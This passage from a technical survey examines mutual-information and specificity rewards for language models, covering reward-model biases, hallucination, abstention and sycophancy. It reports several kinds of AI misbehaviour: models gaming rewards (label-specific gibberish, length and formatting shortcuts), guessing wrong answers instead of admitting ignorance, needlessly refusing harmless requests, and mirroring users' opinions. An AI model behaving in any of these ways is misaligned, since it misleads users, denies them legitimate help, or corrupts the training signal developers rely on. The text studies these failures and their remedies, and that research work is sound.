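Some researchers reward mutual information with something other than the prompt's content. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, add a meaningless label z to each question, such as "Strategy 3", and reward responses that reveal which label the model received. The quantity is I(Y;Z|X), the conditional mutual information between response and label with the question held fixed. It is part of the variety within a prompt:

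H(Y|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + H(Y|X,Z)

This is the variety that *Artificial Hivemind* and the one-word census found lacking, whereas the other rewards in this section aim at differences between prompts. Scoring well on one kind of reward doesn't guarantee scoring well on the other. For example, if a model always answered "I don't know" under label 1 and "It depends" under label 2, whatever the question, its responses would identify the label perfectly but carry no information about the prompt.

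The purpose is to raise the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Suppose two labels each lead to correct answers 50% of the time. One attempt with each label then has a 75% chance of producing at least one correct answer. If the success rates are 90% and 10% instead, the average is the same but that chance rises to 91%.

Shah and colleagues trained models on GSM8K word problems with five labels and tested them on 500 problems. Each cell gives the percentage of problems answered correctly in one attempt, then the percentage answered correctly at least once in five attempts.

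| Model | Before training | Reward for correct answers | Correct answers plus MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.4 / 86.0 | 58.5 / 89.8 | 64.7 / 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 / 90.4 | 84.2 / 93.2 | 78.0 / 94.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 31.2 / 70.4 | 36.2 / 75.6 | 20.4 / 60.6 |

Only Qwen 7B clearly benefited. For Llama, the extra reward raised the score by 0.8 points over five attempts but lowered it by 6.2 points on a single attempt. The smallest model did worse than before training. These results come from the best of the runs that the researchers judged successful. For Llama and the smallest model, they judged only one of the four settings they tried with mutual information successful.

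Many of the other runs collapsed into a separate kind of gibberish for each label, as also happens with too much SAMI training. The way the reward is computed may encourage this. True mutual information with five labels can't exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, because once a response has revealed its label, later tokens can't add information about it. But the reward compares each token with an equal mixture of the predictions under all five labels, even after earlier tokens have made the label obvious. A model can therefore keep increasing its reward for as long as its text differs between labels. In one run the average reward reached 8.05.

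The surviving strategies often differed in form but not in method. One Qwen model answered in Spanish under one label, in Chinese under another and in the style of program code under a third. In one Llama model, one label produced chaotic, self-referential text that was correct 54.6% of the time, compared with 72% to 79% for the other four labels. Shah and colleagues prove that more mutual information means more success over repeated attempts, but the proof assumes that responses which differ more in wording also differ more in their chance of being correct. Translating a response into Spanish changes its wording but may not change that chance.

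A KL penalty made training more stable. When the smallest model was trained on mutual information without any reward for correct answers, its success over five attempts fell to 62.0%. With the penalty, it was 71.2%, slightly above the starting level. The penalty may even make the mutual information reward unnecessary. In a toy arithmetic task, a small model rewarded only for correct answers reached 79.3% with either one attempt or five, because its attempts had become identical. Adding mutual information to the reward lowered success with one attempt to 39.0% but raised success with five to 89.7%. Adding a mild KL penalty instead raised both, to 90.8% and 94.0%.

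## Reward models and human ratings that check whether a response fits its prompt

The methods so far use a model's probabilities to measure how well a response fits its prompt. Developers can also ask people to rate the fit, or rely on a reward model's quality scores to reflect it.

### Asking people whether a reply is specific

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google tested Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Crowd workers first judged whether a reply made sense in the conversation and, if it did, whether it was specific to that conversation. "That's nice" makes sense after "I love tennis" but would fit dozens of other remarks, whereas a reply that mentions Roger Federer is specific. The overall score, the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA), is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the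 percentage judged specific.

The second question matters because a bot can make sense just by being vague. The researchers built a test bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT. None of the test bot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT. DialoGPT ran without reranking because Microsoft had not released its backward model.

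In free conversation, Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%. People's replies made sense 97% of the time but were specific only 75% of the time, so a reward that penalized every generic reply would push a model to be more specific than people are. Raters also agreed less on whether a reply was specific (66%) than on whether it made sense (76%).

Meena did not penalise generic replies. It sampled 20 replies and kept the most probable one, which is the opposite of favouring high PMI. Across versions of the model, differences in how well they predicted real conversations accounted for 94% of the variation in specificity on a fixed set of prompts. Better prediction therefore removed much of the dullness that earlier researchers had used mutual information to reduce. The search method still mattered, since a comparable model using beam search answered "Why do you like the ocean?" with near-copies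 of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean."

Adiwardana and colleagues used the ratings to compare chatbots and decoding settings. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) also used ratings of this kind to train Google's next chatbot, which they describe in *LaMDA*. Crowd workers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and others labelled whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict these labels for new replies, and used the predictions to rank candidate replies.

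They added the third label because a reply can be specific and still say very little. In their example, a reply to "How do I throw a ball?" advises picking the ball up and then throwing it. The reply counts as specific because it repeats the question's content, so human labels can reward copying much as PMI does.

### How a reward model can ignore the prompt

Most reward models learn from overall preferences, without a separate label for specificity. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the usual training loss is

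−log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r))

Both responses answer the same prompt, so a reward model can lower this loss without using the prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of the chosen responses are longer, a model that only counts tokens will be right 80% of the time. In the 700,000 pairs they used, about 60% of the chosen responses were longer. Bold type, an agreeable tone or a stock opening can also serve as a shortcut. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that some link between length and preference is hard to avoid, because people like detailed answers and detail takes more words.

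Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, measured the difference between a strong public reward model's scores for the two responses in each pair, then replaced the prompt with random prompts from the same dataset. The differences stayed centred on their original values. If the model had been scoring how well responses fit their prompts, most of the differences should have shrunk, since neither response answers a random prompt.

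A reward of this kind favours the same features under every prompt, so it can't make responses depend more on their prompts. This weakness is still common. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs covering 13 ways to get an undeserved high score, and found severe failures on some of them.

### Splitting the score in two

Mao and colleagues divide the difference between two responses' scores into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. The prompt-free part, g, shows which response the reward model would prefer if it did not know the prompt. The prompt-related part is whatever the prompt adds. They choose g so that, once it is subtracted, the reward model has no average preference across the prompts that could have led to this pair:

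average over x′ of σ(r(x′,y₁) − r(x′,y₂) − g) = 1/2

The left side falls steadily as g rises, so a simple search finds the answer without training a second model.

Suppose two prompts are equally likely to have produced the same pair of responses. The reward model scores the first response 3 points higher than the second under one prompt and 1 point higher under the other. Then g is 2, because σ(1) and σ(−1) average one half. Subtracting g leaves a prompt-related part of +1 under the first prompt and −1 under the second. Under the second prompt, the reward model therefore scores the first response higher even though the prompt-related part favours the second response.

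The average weights each prompt by how likely it is to produce both responses. When the responses are so specific that only one prompt could have produced them, that prompt gets all the weight and g equals the whole difference. The method then treats the entire preference as prompt-free, even if it depends on a careful reading of the prompt. The "information" in the paper's title is the mutual information between the prompt-related and prompt-free preferences, not the PMI of a response. The derivation requires this mutual information to be zero.

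Mao and colleagues use the split to decide which pairs to train on. At each step they update the reward model on pairs with a small or negative g and return the others to the pool for later. The reward model already ranks a pair with a large g correctly for reasons unrelated to the prompt, so training on it would mostly strengthen the bias. Training on a pair with a negative g helps correct the bias because the pair goes against it.

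The researchers first tested this on data in which 80% of the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses, rose from 50.6% to 55.8% for a model with 1 billion parameters. With ordinary preference data and Llama 3 8B, it rose from 72% to 82%. They don't use the prompt-related part alone as a reward, because real scores may not divide neatly into a sum.

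### Adding answers to other prompts

Liu and colleagues change the training data instead. For each prompt they take the two original responses and four responses to two other prompts, then add new comparisons by two rules:

- A response to this prompt beats a response to another prompt, even if people had originally rejected it.
- Two responses to other prompts tie.

This gives eight new wins and six ties per prompt. A chosen response full of bold type now also loses under other prompts, so bold type predicts the winner less well. Most of the new comparisons are too easy for a model to learn anything from, so the researchers ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million training examples, including the originals.

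The wins have the same form as MIPO's pairs, so an ideal reward model trained on them alone would learn PMI. The training data still includes the original human preferences, so this reward model also learns which of two relevant responses people prefer.

Liu and colleagues' proof does not fully establish their claim that the new data removes the influence of features unrelated to the prompt. A reward model could score relevant responses above irrelevant ones, score two irrelevant ones equally, and still favor the longer of two relevant ones. Such a model would fit every added example and keep the length bias.

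In practice the bias did shrink. When the reward model chose the best of 8 responses from Gemma 2 9B, the average length of its choices fell from 3,072 characters to 1,770. The researchers also used each reward model to pick training pairs for DPO and compared the resulting chat models on AlpacaEval 2:

| Reward model | Win rate adjusted for length | Plain win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
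| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| Corrected for length only | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

RRM raised the adjusted win rate by 19 points but the plain win rate by only 2, so its main benefit was winning about as often with much shorter responses. A method that corrects only for length achieved most of the adjusted gain, but RRM doesn't require anyone to identify the bias in advance. When the researchers added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses, an ordinary reward model learned to favour it, and RRM was less affected.

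Other teams have also had good results with RRM. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) calls the approach effective. When Mao and colleagues compared methods on Llama 3 8B, RRM scored 77% on RewardBench, halfway between the scores for ordinary training and their own method.

### Recovering the prompt from the response

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure fit separately and build it into the reward model's training. Their prompt decoder resembles the backward models used for reranking, but predicts an embedding of the prompt instead of its words. They collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. An existing network turned each response into a list of features, of which at most 192 were active. The decoder learned a linear map from these features to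 the prompt's embedding. The four responses to each prompt share its subject but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to rely on the subject.

The squared prediction error, s, is low when the response reveals what the prompt was about. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread, −s is proportional to log p(x|y) plus a constant. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference in −s is then proportional to the difference in PMI.

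The decoder stays frozen while the reward model trains with the loss

−log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r) + k(s_c − s_r))

Suppose the reward model scores both responses equally and the chosen one has the lower error, so that k(s_c − s_r) is −0.64. The sigmoid then gives 0.35 instead of 0.50. The update is proportional to one minus this value, so it grows from 0.50 to 0.65. If the chosen response has the higher error by the same amount, the update shrinks to 0.35. The reward model therefore learns more from preferences for the response with the lower decoder error, and ideally ends up with its ordinary score minus k times the error. Lu and colleagues set k to 64,000 for their larger model because the errors of chosen and rejected responses differ so little.

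To test the decoder, GPT-4o-mini was used to rewrite 300 preferred responses to be longer or more sycophantic. The decoder gave the original a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. When the training data had only one response per prompt, this fell to 79.3%, and using four times as many prompts raised it only to 83.3%. Varied responses to each prompt therefore helped more than extra prompts did.

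The table compares this method with RRM on RewardBench. All the reward models start from Gemma 2 9B, but Liu and colleagues trained on ten times as many original pairs and used a model that reads both responses together.

| Study and training method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: ordinary | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| Liu and colleagues: RRM | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
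| Lu and colleagues: ordinary | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| Lu and colleagues: RRM | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 84.4 |
| Lu and colleagues: prompt decoder | 94.7 | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 85.4 |

Both repairs raise the average and help on hard chat questions, but their other effects are less consistent. RRM improved safety and hurt reasoning in the first study but did the reverse in the second, where the researchers had to adapt its ties to a different kind of reward model. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM also scored higher than the prompt decoder, 75.5% to 74.5%, when averages were weighted by the number of test pairs.

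A more direct test used rewritten answers to everyday requests. Given two long answers of equal length, one of which drifted off topic, the ordinary reward model scored the relevant one higher 50% of the time, no better than chance. The new model, which adds the decoder, did so 64% of the time. Length also determined about three quarters of the ordinary model's choices between long and short versions of the same answer, but had almost no effect on the new model's choices. The benefit to users may be small, since choosing the best of 8 responses with the new model raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.3% to 49.9% and left the plain win rate at 41.0%.

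The decoder can't distinguish a true answer from a false one on the same subject. It can also penalize a refusal, which may look off topic compared with a harmful answer that complies. Lu and colleagues switched the adjustment off when the chosen response fit the prompt much worse than the rejected one, which affected about 7% of pairs, but the safety score still fell.

### Do people prefer responses with more information about the prompt?

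Lu and colleagues found that their decoder had a lower error on the response people chose than on the one they rejected only 48.7% of the time. They take this as a sign that the decoder adds something human labels lack. It also means that once both responses address the prompt, how closely each one fits it barely helps predict which one people will prefer.

In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two 7-billion-parameter models to study the mutual information between requests and responses in 20,000 pairs from a safety dataset, half with harmless requests and half with harmful ones. The rejected responses tended to have higher mutual information with the request when it was harmless, while the preferred responses did when it was harmful. The researchers suggest that good answers to harmless requests are dense and hard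 to predict, while poor ones follow familiar patterns, and that cautious answers to harmful requests are also easy to predict.

Their measure is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the request minus its average uncertainty with the request, which differs from PMI. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1 without the request, and the request reverses these. The uncertainty is unchanged, so the measure is zero, although "no" has a PMI of log 9, or 2.2. The measure therefore shows how much the request reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token, whether or not the response contains the tokens to which the model gives high probability.

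The contrast condition may explain part of the result for harmful requests. A standard refusal is much easier to predict after a harmful request than without a prompt, but it could follow almost any harmful request, so it would look generic if the contrast were other harmful requests. The preferred responses in this half were also the ones labelled safe, so the result is weak evidence about whether people like specific answers.

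Zhao and colleagues use mutual information to weight responses in DPO, not to reward them. The response in each pair with more mutual information gets less weight, so that the model doesn't overfit to that response. For Qwen2 7B, this raised the share of safe responses on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, from 84% with ordinary DPO to 92%. So the difference in mutual information within a pair was useful for balancing training, but it didn't indicate which response was better.

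### Asking a model to judge specificity

If people's preferences don't measure specificity, a developer might ask a language model to judge it. *PromptNCE* tested how well models can estimate PMI from instructions alone, using three datasets in which many people's answers give the true values. In one, people see a word such as "shove" and say the first word that comes to mind. "Push" follows "shove" 94% of the time but makes up 0.05% of all answers, so its PMI is 7.54.

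Asking Claude Sonnet 4 for the PMI directly worked worse than asking separately for p(y|x) and p(y) and subtracting their logarithms. For p(y|x), the best approach was to show the model several candidate answers plus the option "other", so that it didn't have to divide all the probability among the listed answers. The table gives rank correlations with the true PMI for 500 pairs per dataset, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

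| Dataset | Best estimate from the model | Model's p(y\|x) with the true p(y) | Rarity of the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Emotions in online comments | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.78 | about 0 |

On the first two datasets, the main difficulty was knowing how common each answer is. Ranking answers by their true rarity, without looking at the prompt, beat the model's best estimates on both. On the emotion data, adding the model's p(y|x) to the true frequencies made the ranking worse. Only the results on the third dataset, which has just three possible answers, show that the model can judge how a particular prompt changes the probabilities.

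Asking repeatedly won't remove the errors, because a judge's ratings of specificity can be consistent but wrong. Over ten runs on 50 word pairs, the model's rankings of p(y|x) correlated at 0.86 with one another but only about 0.43 with the truth.

The approach did better on a more practical task. A teacher wrote summaries of what 100 programming students understood, and the researchers compared each with a generic summary that would suit any student. Claude read a summary and several pieces of code, then estimated which piece the student in the summary had written. The teacher's summary scored higher than the generic one in 88% of comparisons using code the teacher had seen, and in 74% using code the student wrote later. A score computed from the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was higher for the teacher's summary in only 27% and 18% of comparisons. The Llama model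 was much weaker than Claude, so the gap doesn't show that asking a model for an estimate is generally better than computing a score from its token probabilities. Telling an expert's summary from a generic one is also easier than ranking two competent responses.

These results favour asking a judge of specificity to match a response to its prompt rather than score it out of ten. The judge would see the response, its prompt and several similar prompts, and choose which prompt the response answers, or "none of these". The judge would not have to guess how common the response is, but developers would still need a separate check for responses that only restate the prompt.

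## Refusals, hedges and admissions of ignorance

A response that would fit many prompts can still be the right one. "I don't know" is honest if the model doesn't know the answer, and "I can't help with that" is a justified reply to a request for help with a poisoning, though it would be evasive if the question were about boiling eggs. PMI doesn't measure whether such a reply is justified or evasive. These replies are common across prompts, so a PMI reward lowers them relative to specific answers, including specific answers that are false or harmful.

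### Guessing an obscure birthday

Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a little-known person, and the model gives two possible responses these invented probabilities:

| Response | p(y\|x) | p(y) | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.6 | 0.01 | 4.1 |
| One particular date | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 9.2 |

The model assigns "I don't know" 60 times the probability of the date, but the date has more than twice the PMI. When the penalty weight λ is zero, "I don't know" scores higher by log 60, or 4.1, and this gap shrinks by 9.2 for each unit of λ. The date scores higher once λ exceeds 0.44, which corresponds to a guidance strength γ of 1.8 for whole responses.

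The problem is worse with sampling, because there are many dates to guess. Suppose the remaining 40% of the probability covers forty dates, each with the same figures as the one in the table. At most one date is right, so at least 39 out of 40 guesses are wrong. Without guidance, the model guesses 40% of the time. Reweighting whole responses with γ = 1.08 raises this to half, and γ = 2 raises it to 99%.

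The plausibility cut-off from contrastive decoding offers only partial protection, because it applies to one token at a time. If it applied to whole responses, it would exclude every date, since each has a probability of 0.01, less than a tenth of the 0.6 for "I don't know". But all forty guesses might begin with "She was born on", and that opening passes the cut-off because its combined probability is 0.4. After it, the response can no longer be "I don't know".

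Comparison prompts that are closer to the original would help more. If they ask for the birthdays of other obscure people, a model with no information about any of them should give "I don't know" about the same probability on every prompt, and likewise for any particular date. These responses then have a PMI near zero, while a date that the model associates with this person still has a high PMI, even if the association is false.

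### Models already have reasons to guess

Real models behave much like the one in the example. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that a well-calibrated base model will make such errors on facts that follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

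Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess never has a lower expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article published with the paper, shows how ranking models by accuracy alone can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

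A PMI reward would add to the pressure to guess rather than admit ignorance. A random guess at a birthday earns a point about once in 365 attempts under accuracy scoring, but PMI rewards a wrong date as much as the right one if the prompt raises the probability of both by the same factor.

The harm this does depends on where the answer comes from. Guidance lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, where models answer from memory, but contrasting source sentences made hallucinated translations less common, because the source sentence contains the information needed for the translation.

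### Vaguer answers are more often right

A model that is unsure of an exact date can say "I don't know", but it can also give the date with a hedge such as "probably", or give only the year. A hedge leaves the claim unchanged, and "probably 10 March 1879" doesn't tell the reader whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, measured how much more accurate claims become when they are less precise. They sampled 100 answers to each SimpleQA question from Llama 3 8B and grouped them by meaning. GPT-4o then wrote a series of statements, each vague enough to cover more of the groups than the last. Accuracy rose as the statements became vaguer.

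The researchers also trained a model to rewrite claims for a requested level of confidence. At the lowest level, it kept "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994". At a higher level, it gave only the year. At an even higher level, it said that he was born on a day that "is not a typical or common birthdate", which is almost certainly true but gives the reader almost no information.

In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked four models for the dates and places of birth and death of prominent people. When they kept only the year from each of Ministral 3 3B's dates, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 74.5%, because many of the wrong dates contained the right year.

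They score an error −1, no answer 0, and a correct answer between 0 and 1, depending on how much it narrows down the possibilities on a logarithmic scale. For a date within a range of 1,000 years, the exact day scores 1, the year about 0.54 and the century 0.18. If the model has a probability q of getting the year right, giving the year has an expected score of 0.54q − (1 − q), which is better than giving no answer when q is above 0.65. Giving the exact day has a higher expected score than giving the year only if the chance of getting the day right is more than 77% of the chance of getting the year right.

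PMI has no such break-even point. The PMI of a full date is the PMI of its year plus

log p(day | year, x) − log p(day | year)

where "day" includes the month. If the contrast is an empty prompt, this second part is usually positive even when the model has no idea of the day, because a question about a birthday makes any calendar date more likely. The extra detail then earns a reward without any knowledge behind it.

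To teach models the right level of detail, Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to each question and found the most precise value that at least 16 of them shared. They trained the model to give that value, or to say "I don't know" if the answers had too little in common. The table shows scores for dates, multiplied by 100. "Best fixed level" means cutting all dates to the century for LFM2.5 and to the year for the others. The researchers chose these levels using the test results.

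| Model | Before training | Best fixed level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Training improved all four models, but for Gemma, the largest, a rule of giving only the year worked better than training. Gemma also became less cautious on other kinds of question. Its accuracy on them rose from 25.4% to 36.2%, but its original answers were often better under a rule that ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above an error. The original answers won 47% of comparisons and the new ones 14%. In 916 of the original model's 1,103 wins, the trained model had replaced an admission of ignorance with a wrong answer.

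Accuracy also can't be the only aim. Under the same rule, generic answers such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model, trained or not, because they were nearly always correct.

### Needless refusals

Many models refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, found that a system prompt stressing safety makes this worse. Their remedy, Self-CD, runs the model with and without such a prompt and scores each token w by

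log p(w|s, x) − α [log p(w|s, x) − log p(w|x)]

where s is the safety prompt and α is 2.5. This is classifier-free guidance at γ = 2.5 with the safety prompt as the negative prompt.

Across eight models, the share of harmless requests refused fell from 37.2% to 4.8% on XSTest-Safe and from 29.6% to 6.7% on OKTest. Removing the safety prompt alone lowered the rates to 20.5% and 14.7%, so the subtraction accounts for about half of the fall on XSTest-Safe and a third on OKTest. Shi and colleagues also compared responses to harmful requests and judged those produced with the subtraction nearly as safe as the originals.

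A later test with newer models found a clearer loss of safety. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared Self-CD with their own method, AdaCD. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless requests refused, then the percentage of harmful ones.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Self-CD | AdaCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6 / 99.3 | 19.9 / 91.5 | 16.6 / 99.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.2 / 99.7 | 36.5 / 94.5 | 33.0 / 99.9 |
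| Qwen3 8B | 14.8 / 99.4 | 8.7 / 93.4 | 7.9 / 99.7 |

Self-CD raised the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse from less than 1% to between 5% and 9%. On everyday requests, the helpfulness rating that GPT-4 gave the answers fell from 4.75 to 3.63, so Self-CD also damaged answers that had never been refusals.

AdaCD makes refusal either more or less likely at each of the first few tokens. It runs the model a second time with the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" and finds the most likely token. If the model would also have chosen that token without the prompt, and with nearly as much confidence, AdaCD makes refusal more likely. Otherwise it makes refusal less likely. Averaged over the three models, always making refusal less likely led to refusals of 14.8% of harmless requests and 97.5% of harmful ones, compared with 19.2% and 99.6% for AdaCD. Because AdaCD works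 only on the first few tokens, it took just 2% to 5% longer per token than ordinary decoding, while Self-CD took about twice as long.

The improvement comes from using the model's ordinary judgement of the request, which the difference between two predictions doesn't include. This also limits AdaCD, because if the model would ordinarily comply with a harmful request, AdaCD pushes it further towards complying.

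Anyone who claims to have reduced a model's needless refusals also needs to test it on requests it should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of how models respond to prompts about biological research, included 15 such requests as a control. Eight of its 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, refused them at least 95% of the time. Three others refused them at most 1.3% of the time, so their low refusal rates on legitimate research questions are no evidence of good judgement.

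### When more mutual information means more refusals

Training for mutual information can also make a model refuse more. Before SAMI training, Mistral 7B gave instructions when asked about picking a lock. Afterwards, it declined and recommended a locksmith. One of the principles in its prompt was to respond to illegal, unethical or potentially harmful requests by suggesting alternatives.

SAMI keeps the question fixed and compares a response's probability under different principles. Suppose the refusal has a probability of 0.5 under this principle and 0.02 under its opposite. The average is 0.26, so the refusal's PMI is log(0.5/0.26), or 0.65. If the instructions have a probability of 0.3 under the principle and 0.6 under its opposite, their PMI is −0.41. The refusal scores higher because it depends more on the principle, even though it would fit many other harmful requests.

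The choice of contrast condition can change the result completely. Suppose a model with a safety instruction refuses a harmful request in standard words with a probability of 0.9. With other invented figures, the refusal's PMI might be:

| Contrast condition | Probability of the refusal | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts of all kinds | 0.01 | 4.5 |
| Other harmful requests, same instruction | 0.9 | 0 |
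| Same request, no instruction | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Same request, opposite instruction | 0.05 | 2.9 |

The 4.5 in the first row is low compared with the score of a long, detailed answer to the harmful request, which could easily reach 50. In the last two rows, that answer would probably score below zero, because the safety instruction makes it less likely. Contrasts that vary the request therefore tend to work against refusals, while those that vary the safety instruction tend to favour them. Self-CD also varies the instruction but has the opposite effect, because it uses the safety prompt as the negative prompt.

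SAMI also sometimes turned a refusal into an answer. The original model refused a request for pranks involving a pen. The trained model ruled out illegal or unethical pranks and suggested harmless ones, such as hiding a folded message in a book, although it listed one of its five ideas twice. These examples don't show how often either change happened, because Fränken and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

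### Rewarding abstention separately

Since PMI can't tell whether an admission of ignorance is warranted, a developer needs a separate reward that can. Kalai and colleagues suggest putting a confidence target t in the prompt and telling the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability q of being right, the expected score for answering is

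q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t. The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

In the birthday example, suppose a guess has a 1% chance of being right. At t = 0.5, its expected score is −0.98, but its PMI is 5.1 nats higher than that of "I don't know". If a developer added the two rewards together, each point of the score would have to count for more than 5.2 nats for guessing to have a lower expected reward than "I don't know".

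An early attempt to train one model for many confidence targets failed because the model behaved the same whatever the target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this to GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the responses are wrong and half say "I don't know", the wrong ones get −1 and the others get +1, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the size of the penalty had almost no effect.

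He and colleagues removed the division. This let the very large penalties at high targets dominate training, so they also scaled down the rewards at those targets as training went on. With a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, short of the requested 90%, so the model was still overconfident at the highest target.

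Even a single fixed penalty can make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) reports that this can happen early in training with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the model has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this kind of collapse. It favours having the model always answer and state its confidence, with a reward for correctness and a smaller one for accurate confidence. A separate system or the user can then decide which answers to trust. But collapse isn't inevitable. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

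### Refusals that explain themselves

Specificity can help to choose among ways of declining to answer, once a separate reward has determined whether the model should answer. "I know she was born in 1952, but I don't know the day" is more useful than "I don't know", and so is asking for the detail that would clarify an ambiguous question. Both also have higher PMI than the stock reply. A developer could compare refusals only with refusals and answers only with answers, so that the specificity reward never favours a guess over an admission of ignorance. None of these studies tested this.

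SAMI's responses show both the benefit and the risk. When asked for an actor's email address, the original model declined and suggested contacting his management or social media accounts. The trained model also explained that people's personal information was "not within the scope of my constitution", and added his official website and fan clubs to the suggestions. Mentioning a constitution can earn reward because it helps to identify the hidden prompt, but it means nothing to the user.

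"I don't know when Adam Kalai was born" would also earn a high PMI just by repeating the name in the question. The reward should therefore count what a refusal adds, such as the missing fact, the reason or a practical alternative. Someone also has to check that the reason is true. In the lock-picking example, the trained model said that picking locks is illegal in most jurisdictions, which is doubtful because many places allow people to pick their own locks.

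## Sycophancy: when the response depends on the user's opinion

A sycophantic model fits its answer to the user's opinion, identity or wish for approval where these should make no difference. A reward for specificity discourages stock flattery, which is one form of sycophancy. If a model opens 30% of its responses with "Great question!" whatever the question is, the phrase has a PMI of zero against other prompts, and almost any opening that relates to the question scores higher. But the reward encourages mirroring the user's view. "You're right that this tax cut will pay for itself" is likely only after a user has made that claim, so its PMI is high whether or not the claim is true.

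Researchers who measure agreement distinguish it from praise and a warm tone. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tells its model judge to count these as agreement only if they endorse the content of the user's position.

A model can also mirror users' opinions without changing its wording. Suppose users propose different values for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, and a model tells each of them "Yes, that's right." The text is always the same, so a user's opinion can't be inferred from it, but the model endorses a different number each time. To detect this kind of mirroring, Y has to stand for the position a response takes, not its text.

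### Splitting the prompt into question and opinion

Let Q be the question and U the user's opinion about the answer. The information that responses carry about the whole prompt then splits exactly:

I(Y;Q,U) = I(Y;Q) + I(Y;U|Q)

The first part is how much responses reveal about the question, and the second is how much more they reveal about the user's opinion once the question is known. A reward for the total increases with both.

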